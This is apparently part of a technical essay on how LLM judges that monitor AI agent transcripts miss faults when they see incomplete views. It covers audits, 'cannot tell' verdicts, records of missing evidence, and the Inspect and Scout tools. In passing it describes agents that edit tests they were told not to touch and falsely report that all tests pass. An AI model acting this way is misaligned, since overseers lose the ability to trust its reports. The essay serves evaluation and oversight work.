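The longer view was much worse, and the drop recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random set of entries. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the longer of two views is the better standard. If the "full" view includes an incomplete record that looks authoritative, its verdicts may be the wrong ones when the two views disagree.

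When a judge returns scores instead of verdicts, the evaluator can report how much the scores change. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had judges score each action of an agent, first with only the run so far and then with later steps visible. In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The judge Jev scored opening the microwave 0.20 at first, 0.66 once it could see the agent heat the mug, and 0.76 with the whole run. A judge may thus give a necessary step a low score when the transcript ends early.

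### Labels that share the blind spot

The two-view comparison shows how much the verdicts change, but not which verdict is right. To find that out, evaluators usually compare the judge with human labels, and a common mistake is to have people label the same reduced view that the judge reads. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are faulty, and the evidence for 6 of those faults is in the removed material. A careful person and a careful judge would both flag the other 4 and pass everything else. They would agree on all 100 runs while missing 60% of the faults.

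*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, deliberately gave its three expert annotators exactly the information that the judge had. This is the right way to test whether a model judges the available evidence as experts would. But even high agreement can't show whether information that neither the experts nor the judge had would have changed their verdicts.

Using a stronger model to write the labels can cause the same problem even with a full view. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge that shares the labelling model's blind spot will score well on the cases both get wrong. It used three independent human annotators instead. For some questions, a program can also provide the reference. Smyth and colleagues, for example, determined from the tool calls which files an agent had opened.

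Labels therefore have to come from a fuller record than the judge sees, including the artifacts if the question is about the result. Dubois and colleagues also recommend that labelers not know the judge's verdict.

Reviewing only the runs that a judge flags can reveal false alarms but not missed faults. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an extreme example from a food-ordering agent in commercial use. The automated check that could block a release flagged none of 100 conversations, so a review limited to flagged conversations would have had none to examine. People who read all 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects.

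In that case, the flags were missing because the developers had never connected the judge's quality scores to the check that blocked releases, not because the judge saw too little. The judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. An evaluator who finds missed faults should therefore read the judge's explanations before concluding that the judge needs to see more.

### A full-view audit

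A full-view audit re-judges some of the runs from their complete records to estimate how many faults the judge missed when reading a reduced view. Suppose a judge reads a reduced view of 1,000 runs, flags 50 and passes 950. The evaluator then re-judges all 50 flagged runs and a random fifth (190) of the passed runs from the complete record.

| Verdict on the reduced view | Runs | Re-judged | Found faulty | Estimated faulty runs |
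|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Passed | 950 | 190 | 6 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 51 | 75 |

The audit checked all 50 flagged runs but only a fifth of the 950 passes, so each re-judged pass stands for five. The 6 faults found among the re-judged passes therefore imply about 30 among all 950. Adding the 45 flagged runs that were faulty gives an estimated total of 75, so the judge's recall on the reduced view is 45 / 75 = 60%. Without scaling up the 6, the recall estimate would be 45 / 51 = 88%, which is far too high.

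The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six faults. The 95% interval for 6 out of 190 is 1.2% to 6.7%, or about 11 to 64 missed faults among the 950 passes. The total is then between 56 and 109 faulty runs, and recall is between 41% and 80%. Re-judging 380 passes and finding 12 faults would narrow the interval for recall to about 46–74%.

The method comes from medical testing, where doctors often perform a biopsy only on patients with an abnormal scan. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the method with 500 invented patients. Of 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy suggests that the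 scan detects 91% of cancers, but the corrected figure is 57%.

Cronin and Vickers show that the correction is unreliable when the check finds very few missed cases. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the estimate from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Similarly, if the audit of runs had found no faults in the 190 passes it checked, there could still be about 18 missed faults among the 950, and recall could be as low as 71%.

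The correction assumes that a run's chance of being audited depended only on the judge's verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the results become biased if doctors also use information other than the test result to decide which patients to check. An evaluator who audits passed runs because they look suspicious introduces the same bias.

The evaluator can check some kinds of runs more often than others, as long as it samples randomly within each kind and scales up each kind's fault count separately. Suppose the 950 passes consist of 700 short runs and 250 long ones. The evaluator re-judges 70 short runs and finds 1 fault, then re-judges 100 long runs and finds 8. Scaling the counts separately gives an estimate of 10 + 20 = 30 missed faults, while pooling them would give about 50. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends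 the correction to several screening tests. Similarly, an evaluator with two judges can sample from each combination of their verdicts.

The audit also depends on the accuracy of the second judgment. If a model with a 2% false-alarm rate re-judges the 190 passes, it will wrongly flag about 4 of them. These could account for most of the 6 new faults, so a person should confirm each one.

Some of the 30 missed faults may be the judge's own errors, unrelated to the reduced view. To check, the evaluator can give the original judge the full view of the 6 faulty passes. If it flags 4 of them, the reduced view is probably responsible for about two thirds of the missed faults, although 6 runs give only a rough estimate.

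### Using the audit to correct later results

With the audit's estimates, an evaluator can correct the flag rate on later runs from the same agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. The formula is

true fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

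In the audit, the judge flagged 5 of about 925 clean runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.54%. If it flags 4% of the next batch and its recall is 60%, the estimated fault rate is (4 − 0.54) / (60 − 0.54), or about 5.8%. With recall between 41% and 80%, the fault rate could be from 4.4% to 8.6%.

The correction works only if recall stays the same, and recall can change when the agent starts to make different mistakes. The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, as Zhang, Wang and Lei note, because it gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the true rate is. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits under pressure, reports the uncorrected estimate as its main result and the corrected one as a check on how much judge errors matter. This is sensible when the error rates come from a small audit, because readers can see how much the result depends on that audit.

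### Seeded and natural faults

An audit of natural runs finds few faults if faults are rare. An evaluator can produce as many as needed by seeding, which means inserting known faults into correct runs, as Mohammadi did. The evaluator can then test the reduced view without a judge by building it before and after inserting a fault. If the text is the same, the view hides that fault.

But whoever designs the seeded faults decides how common each type is. Mohammadi inserted six types in equal numbers. In the model-driven runs, the only faults the checker found were early stops, and the step-checking judge caught these far less often than the seeded ones.

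Seeded tests can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required the agent to make its tool calls in the scripted sequence. The rule caught all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and it flagged none of the clean scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-model runs that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once. The clean scripted runs all followed the same sequence, so they could not show whether the rule would flag harmless variation.

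An evaluator can combine the two approaches by planting something in the task and letting the agent make its own mistakes. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files for review but let the agents decide what to read and report. They first checked that a model given only the relevant files could find each defect, and that it no longer reported the defect after they removed it from the files.

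Seeded faults best show which kinds of fault a view hides, while an audit of natural runs best shows how many it hides in practice.

### When no full view exists

If a provider encrypts the model's reasoning, the evaluator can't compare verdicts made with and without it. The closest substitute is to run the comparison on another model whose reasoning is readable. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how instructions to pursue profit affect models' behaviour, re-scored all 3,600 of its trials with the reasoning hidden. The labels agreed in 94% of cases. Roughly 200 changed, some perhaps because of noise in the judges' labelling, but the study's main effect changed only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

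A result like this applies to the encrypted model only if that model's reasoning contains similar evidence, which the evaluator can't check. It also may not apply to other questions, such as those about motive. If the provider returns summaries, the evaluator can have another model summarise the readable reasoning and also test the judge on those summaries, but the provider's summaries may omit different things.

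The provider could also run the evaluator's judge on the original reasoning and return only the verdicts. The evaluator would have to trust the provider to run the judge correctly, but would learn how many verdicts change.

Artifacts are easier to deal with if the evaluator sets up an audit before the runs start. Keeping the complete environment for a random fifth of the runs would allow an audit like the one above without storing every environment.

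Without an audit or a substitute, we can only calculate the worst-case range. In the 1,000 runs above, 45 faults are confirmed and we have no information about the 950 passes, so anywhere from 45 to 995 runs could be faulty.

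## Letting a judge say it cannot tell, and recording what it did not see

To calculate a worst-case range, an evaluator has to know which runs the judge couldn't assess. A judge allowed to answer only yes or no doesn't identify those runs. When the deciding evidence is missing, its answer depends mostly on how the evaluator worded the question.

In the test-log example, the failed test is in the part of the log the judge can't see. If the evaluator asks whether the log shows a failed test, the judge will say no, and the agent passes. If the evaluator asks whether the log shows that all six suites passed, the judge will also say no, and the agent fails. Both answers are correct for the text the judge has, but neither shows whether the agent's report was true.

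A judge without evidence may also rely on what it expects such runs to look like. The 2026 survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* warns that a judge that does this can penalise a valid approach it doesn't know.

Software can also erase doubts the judge expressed. Since March 2026, when Scout can't parse a reply, it has asked the judge again with feedback on the format. A judge that answers a yes-or-no question with "I can't determine this" may therefore choose yes or no on the second attempt. One example in Meridian Labs' documentation checks whether the first word of the reply is "yes" and stores anything else, including "Unclear", as "false".

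### A third answer with a reason

Evaluators can avoid this by allowing a third verdict, "cannot tell", when what the judge saw is compatible with both yes and no. The judge should also choose a reason from a short list and name the missing item, such as "the output of the third test suite". A program or a person can then look for that item in the full record and give it to the judge.

| Reason | Example | What the evaluator can do |
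|---|---|---|
| Message missing | The view has no system message | Restore the message |
| Output cut | A test log stops before the third suite | Supply the missing passage |
| Reasoning unavailable | The question is about motive, and the provider encrypted the reasoning | Ask for access or drop the question |
| Artifact missing | The agent says it saved a spreadsheet, but the judge can't open it | Supply the file |
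| Question unclear | Two readings of a rule give different verdicts | Rewrite the question |

More evidence won't help when the question is unclear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that items with several defensible ratings are very common, and that the way evaluators collect human ratings affects which judge looks best. People who label the runs used to test a judge therefore need the option to answer "cannot tell", just as the judge does. If they have to choose pass or fail, a justified "cannot tell" from the judge will count as an error.

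Evaluators also need to distinguish "cannot tell" from a failure of the judge. Dubois and colleagues describe automated judges that refuse to analyse a transcript, with replies such as "I cannot assess this", and recommend clearer instructions. A judge that correctly detected a gap could give the same reply, and its stated reason helps an evaluator tell the two cases apart. Scout's option to answer "none" when no label applies differs from both, because the judge has reached a conclusion.

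A judge can sometimes reach a verdict even when material is missing. For example, one visible failure is enough to disprove a claim that no test ever failed. In other cases, the judge can answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions where they should answer some parts and decline others. In the test-log example, the judge can tell that the sixth suite passed but not whether the third did. Asking about each suite separately lets it report the sixth result and answer "cannot tell" for the third.

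Allowing "cannot tell" as an answer also changes how a program should merge verdicts on the segments of a long run. If the question is whether something ever happened, a yes on any segment should make the whole verdict yes. If there is no yes but at least one "cannot tell", the whole verdict should be "cannot tell". It should be no only if the verdict on every segment is no. Scout lets evaluators write such a rule. In the invented run, a judge that sees the edit but not the ban could answer "cannot tell, because the instructions are in another segment", which is better than a wrong no. But every segment lacks the rest of the run, so a cautious judge might answer "cannot tell" every time. It is better to ask the judge something it can answer from a single segment, such as which files the agent changed, and compare the answers with the rules afterwards.

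### Telling the judge what is missing

A judge often can't notice a gap, especially when software removes whole messages or cuts text without a mark. The program that builds the view knows what it removed, so it can add a notice to the prompt. For the invented run, the notice could read:

> This view contains 22 of the run's 23 messages. The system message is missing. The evaluator shortened 3 of the 10 tool results, but the agent received them in full. The provider withheld the agent's reasoning. No files are included.

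The notice identifies who made each cut, as a good truncation mark does. Scout can insert the run's total message count into a prompt, along with any other values the evaluator supplies. According to Meridian Labs, since April 2026 Scout has also distinguished full, summarised and redacted reasoning in the text the judge reads.

Warning a judge about missing steps won't necessarily change its verdict. Mohammadi's reply-only judge received such a warning and still flagged a third of the clean runs. Instructions to abstain appear to work better for some gaps than for others. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* recounts Setiawan's (2026) finding that small models followed them well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

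A shortened transcript can have both problems. For example, it may omit a failed test but keep the agent's misleading final message that all tests pass. The prompt should therefore also state that the agent's message is not a substitute for the tool output.

### Whether judges abstain when they should

Most of the evidence comes from question answering, not judging transcripts, and it is mixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the context is insufficient, while small models sometimes abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models also fail on unanswerable questions, although the models it tested are now well over a year old.

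One cause is the way developers score models. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) notes that grading every answer as right or wrong rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, a guess can only help. Suppose a wrong answer instead costs c points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p)c points from answering, which is more than zero only if

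p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 4 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. An evaluator could put this rule in the judge's prompt, but the judge would need to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable signal. Asking the judge to name the missing evidence is more useful because someone can check whether the judge was shown that evidence.

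A model may also notice a gap and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model detects that a necessary condition is missing and whether it abstains. An evaluator can look for the same problem in a judge's explanations. If a judge writes "the middle of the log is not shown" and then returns a pass, it has detected the gap and may need a better answer format rather than better evidence.

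*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested a third answer directly on judges of text and images. It gave them altered samples and let them answer "N/A" when they couldn't properly evaluate a response. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL used this option on nearly half of the samples in one category, while LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to judge, seldom used it. The option therefore removed some bad verdicts, but the scores that the judges still gave were as unreliable as before.

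Judges may also abstain too often. A judge that always answers "cannot tell" makes no mistakes but is useless. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes the standard way to report such a system, which is to give both its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases.

An evaluator can measure both problems by giving a judge the same runs with and without the deciding passage. Here is an invented result for two judges and 100 runs:

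| Judge | "Cannot tell" with the passage removed | "Cannot tell" with the passage present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 |
| B | 95 | 40 |

Suppose the deciding passage is missing from 200 of the next 1,000 runs. Judge A would answer "cannot tell" on about 180 of the 1,000 runs and reach a verdict on 60 of the 200 without the passage. Judge B would answer "cannot tell" on 510 of the 1,000 and reach a verdict on only 10 of the 200. Choosing B avoids 50 unsupported verdicts but sends 330 more runs for review. That might be worthwhile for a question about dangerous behaviour, but probably not for one about politeness.

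A verdict reached without the passage can be justified, since other parts of the run may support it or the judge may already know the answer. Removing a passage can also leave traces that real gaps lack. The evaluator should therefore also check a sample of "cannot tell" verdicts on transcripts it did not alter. If the full record often contains nothing that would have changed the answer, the judge is abstaining too readily.

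### Counting the answers

Suppose a judge reads 500 runs, flags 40, clears 360 and answers "cannot tell" for 100. The reported fault rate depends on how the software treats those 100 runs.

| Treatment of the 100 "cannot tell" verdicts | Reported fault rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10% |
| Count them as clean | 8% |
| Count each as half a fault | 18% |
| Count them as faulty | 28% |

The clearest report is that the judge flagged 10% of the 400 runs it could assess, that 100 runs have no verdict, and that the overall rate would be 8% if none of those 100 were flagged and 28% if all of them were. Counting each run without a verdict as half a flag would give a model with 100 uncertain runs the same score as one that clearly misbehaved in 50 of 100. An example in Meridian Labs' documentation does this by converting "unsure" to 0.5.

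Inspect can leave such runs out of its accuracy figure and still count them. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the scorer can return a verdict, stop with an error, or mark the run as unscored. If four runs produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one grader reply that the software can't parse, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the two runs with verdicts. It records the number of unscored runs separately.

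But an evaluator has to use the "unscored" outcome explicitly. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, Inspect by default converts any text value it doesn't recognise to 0. An answer of "cannot tell" would therefore count as a failure if the judge was asked whether the agent succeeded, and as no violation if it was asked whether the agent broke a rule. Returning an empty result creates no score and doesn't increase the unscored count.

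Using a Scout judge inside Inspect can cause a similar problem. Since April 2026, a result with an explanation but no value has been converted to a "no answer" score, which keeps the explanation but counts as 0 by default. Inspect normally uses this label when the agent produced nothing to grade, so using it here would wrongly attribute the judge's uncertainty to the agent.

Averaging over repeated attempts can also hide missing verdicts. If an agent attempts a task twice, and the judge marks one attempt correct and can't assess the other, Inspect by default gives the task an average of 1.0 and counts no tasks as unscored. The log still contains the original results, but the summary makes it look as if the judge assessed both attempts.

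Inspect has five standard reasons for a missing or failed result, such as a refusal or a grader failure. None covers missing evidence, but evaluators can add their own reasons. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains that when one judge answers several questions, Inspect keeps separate counts of scored and unscored results for each question. A judge can then decide whether the agent was polite without having to decide whether its refund was correct.

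### A record for each judgment

The judge's reason explains why it couldn't answer, but an evaluator also needs to know what was missing when the judge did answer. The program that builds the judge's view of the transcript can store that information with each verdict. The record below is for the invented run, judged with Scout's default message filter and a 600-character limit on tool results.

| Field | Entry |
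|---|---|
| Run | leap-year-fix, attempt 17 |
| Hash of the log | 9c41…e07b |
| Selection rule | Everything except system messages; first 600 characters of each tool result |
| Messages shown | 22 of 23 |
| Tool results shortened | 3 of 10, by the evaluator; 14,200 characters removed |
| Form of reasoning | Encrypted |
| Artifacts supplied | None; a copy of the test folder is in storage |
| Judge's input | Fitted in one segment; no overflow |
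| Judge | Example Judge 2, version of October 14, 2026 |
| Hash of the prompt | Template 51d0…a2f6; full prompt b83e…170c |
| Verdict | Cannot tell whether the agent followed its instructions |
| Reasons | Message missing; output cut |
| Questions not assessable | Which files the agent changed; whether it meant to change a test |

Given this record, a fairly obvious next step is for the evaluator to restore the system message and the full list of changed lines, which accounts for 8,400 of the removed characters. The stored test folder would then show whether the edit was still there at the end. The intent would probably remain unclear unless the provider released the reasoning.

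The judge supplies only the verdict, the reasons and the questions it couldn't assess. Software has to fill in the other fields because a judge can't count messages it never received. These fields matter just as much when the verdict is a confident pass, since the judge may not have detected that anything was missing.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, so an evaluator can use it to check that a log is the same one the judge assessed. The evaluator can't recover a deleted log from its hash, so they still need to keep the log.

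The prompt needs two hashes, one of the template and one of the full text, because some prompts change on every call. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that Inspect's default prompts contain a new random code for each request, which prevents text in the agent's answer from imitating the markers around it. Matching template hashes show that two judgments used the same instructions, and the full prompt's hash identifies the exact text used for one judgment.

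The selection rule should also include less obvious settings. For example, Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes a Scout option that keeps only the part of a run after the last compaction. With that option on, "all messages" would be a misleading description of what the judge saw.

### What Inspect and Scout store

Scout already stores much of this information. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* lists the fields in its results table, and the comparison below shows which parts of the record they cover.

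| Part of the record | What Scout stores |
|---|---|
| Run | Identifiers and the log's location, but no hash |
| Selection rule | The judge's parameters and the version of its code, but no separate description of the filter |
| Messages shown | The run's total, but not the number shown |
| Tool results shortened | No count of results or characters |
| Form of reasoning | No separate field |
| Artifacts supplied | No separate field |
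| Judge's input | Errors, but no field for overflow or the number of segments |
| Judge and prompt | The calls to the judge model, but no prompt hash |
| Verdict | The value, original answer, explanation and cited messages |
| Questions not assessable | Only if the evaluator adds this to the answer format |

An evaluator can normally see what the judge was shown by checking the stored model calls. The "input" field is easy to misread because it contains what Scout passed to the judging program, which may remove the system messages before it calls the model. Someone who finds the ban on editing tests in that field could wrongly conclude that the judge had read it.

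Scout also stores the reason the judge model stopped writing. This can show that the judge's reply hit a length limit, but it doesn't show whether software shortened the material the judge read.

Inspect's built-in grader needs a record even more because, by default, it receives only the original request, the agent's final answer and the grading criterion. The evaluator must ask for the full conversation to be included. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had a similar view, which prevented it from detecting skipped checks. The default answers are "correct" and "incorrect", with no option for missing evidence. If the evaluator doesn't choose a grader model, the model under test grades itself, so the record should also include the judge's name.

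An evaluator can use a score's metadata to record what the judge did not see. But when someone edits a score in Inspect, any new metadata replaces the old. The score's history keeps the original, along with the author and reason for the edit, according to UK AISI, but a program that reads only the current score would not find the record of what the judge missed. Anyone who supplies new metadata in an edit therefore has to copy that record into it.

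### What to publish

Readers of a published evaluation don't need thousands of records, but they do need a summary of the losses. The authors should report the share of verdicts affected by each kind of loss and split the results by whether the loss occurred. Here is an invented example for 1,000 runs:

| View | Runs | Flagged | Cleared | Cannot tell | Flag rate where the judge decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
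| Full tool output | 600 | 48 | 546 | 6 | 8.1% |
| Shortened tool output | 400 | 12 | 308 | 80 | 3.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 854 | 86 | 6.6% |

The overall rate of 6.6% hides a much lower rate in the runs with shortened output. Agents may have behaved better in those runs, or the cuts may have hidden their faults. Long runs usually offer more opportunities for mistakes, so the lower rate would be a reason to suspect the cuts. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, so the published results should also include a full-view audit or, without one, the worst-case range.

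An evaluation report should also disclose any access terms the developer set, such as how long the evaluator had access, whether it received full reasoning and which judge models it could use. For example, OpenAI temporarily limited which models UK AISI could use to process reasoning.

Existing recommendations cover parts of this. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input, rubric and decision. It also warns against leaving out significant parts of a run, especially when a language model judges it. Which parts are significant depends on the question. An agent's actions may be enough to show what it can do, but a judge looking for cheating also needs all the instructions and constraints.

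Their case study shows that giving judges a fuller view can reveal flaws in a benchmark. They examined 50 airline customer-service tasks and gave the judges the full prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer. After checking the results by hand, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, because many failures originally counted against agents came from the benchmark.

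Official US and UK guidance largely overlaps because CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, refers evaluators to the guide by Dubois and colleagues. The guide covers selecting messages, validating judges and reviewing runs that a judge didn't flag. It also suggests asking the judge for its confidence, and one of its example judges can answer "unsure". However, under the guide, the treatment of incomplete data depends on the goals of each analysis, and the guide doesn't set out a record of what information the judge lacked for each judgment.

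*DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether the available evidence is enough to answer questions about an agent's conduct, has more specific reporting rules. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge must report the model family, the prompt version, how much repeated judgments vary, the share of malformed replies, and the rate of disagreement or abstention. These figures would reveal a judge that often can't answer. Also reporting the selection rule and the amount of removed text would help explain why.

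### How auditors handle missing evidence

Financial auditors have a more developed rule for insufficient evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) covers what an auditor does when a clean opinion on a company's accounts isn't justified. It distinguishes evidence of an error from a lack of evidence.

| Auditor's finding | Material, but limited in extent | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
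| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and pervasive if it affects much of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them. An adverse opinion means the accounts are wrong, while a disclaimer means the auditor has no opinion on them.

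Suppose a flood destroys the stock and stock records in one of a company's warehouses before the auditor can count the stock. The auditor first looks for other evidence, such as supplier invoices and delivery notes. If these are sufficient, the missing count doesn't affect the opinion. If they aren't, and the stock is material but only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that excludes the stock and explains why. If the flood destroys most of the company's records, the auditor will probably disclaim an opinion.

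The same reasoning applies to a set of runs. If the final databases are missing for 80 of 1,000 runs, the evaluator can look for the same facts in the tool output. If that fails, the report can give a success rate for the other 920 and explain the exclusion. If the provider withheld the reasoning for every run, the evaluator might still report what the agents did but draw no conclusion about their motives.

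ISA 705 also covers companies that restrict the auditor's access. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction and, if it refuses, informs the people who oversee the company and looks for other ways to obtain the evidence. If the missing evidence could have a material and pervasive effect, the auditor must resign where that is practical and legal, or else disclaim an opinion. AI evaluators generally have less power than auditors because they depend on developers for access and no comparable professional standard binds them. But they can still refuse to treat evidence they were not allowed to see as a clean result.

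### Cost, privacy and neglected records

A million records of 2,000 bytes each take up only 2 gigabytes. Reviewing the "cannot tell" verdicts takes more effort. If a person needs 20 minutes for each of the 86 in the example above, the review takes almost 29 hours. An evaluator can reduce this work by first giving the judge the missing passage. The batch services that Scout supports typically halve the price of these extra judge calls but return results more slowly.

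A broader objection is that reading long logs costs too much and the money would be better spent on more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading logs costs less than running the agent again, and that reading a small set of logs closely is more informative than additional runs. Their argument is convincing for a small audit, but it doesn't show that every run needs a full-view judgment.

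Personal data is a stronger reason for caution because the full view may contain names, addresses or private messages. Most of the record is counts and settings, which an evaluator can keep without the underlying text. The judge's explanation may still quote private details, so it needs the same protection as the transcript. Someone could identify a hashed telephone number by trying every possible number, so it is safer to hash the whole log than individual fields. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. If anonymisation removes something the judge needed, the record should include that loss.

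Developers have similar concerns about confidential reasoning. They can let an evaluator publish whether the judge saw the full reasoning, a summary or none, without publishing the reasoning itself. Some of the judge's explanations may have to stay private because they quote the reasoning. Outsiders then can't check those verdicts, but they can see how many depend on evidence they can't inspect.

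People may also ignore even a complete record. Most readers look at the main results table, and some software discards the details. Inspect's quick run summaries, for example, include the value of each score but omit its reason and explanation. The most important information therefore has to be next to the result. Scout gives a judgment's label its own column, which could contain the reason for a "cannot tell" verdict. In a published table, "6.6% of 914 judged runs; 86 could not be judged" takes up little more space than "6.6%". Software could also display a rate only with its coverage, so that readers can see that some verdicts are missing without opening the metadata.
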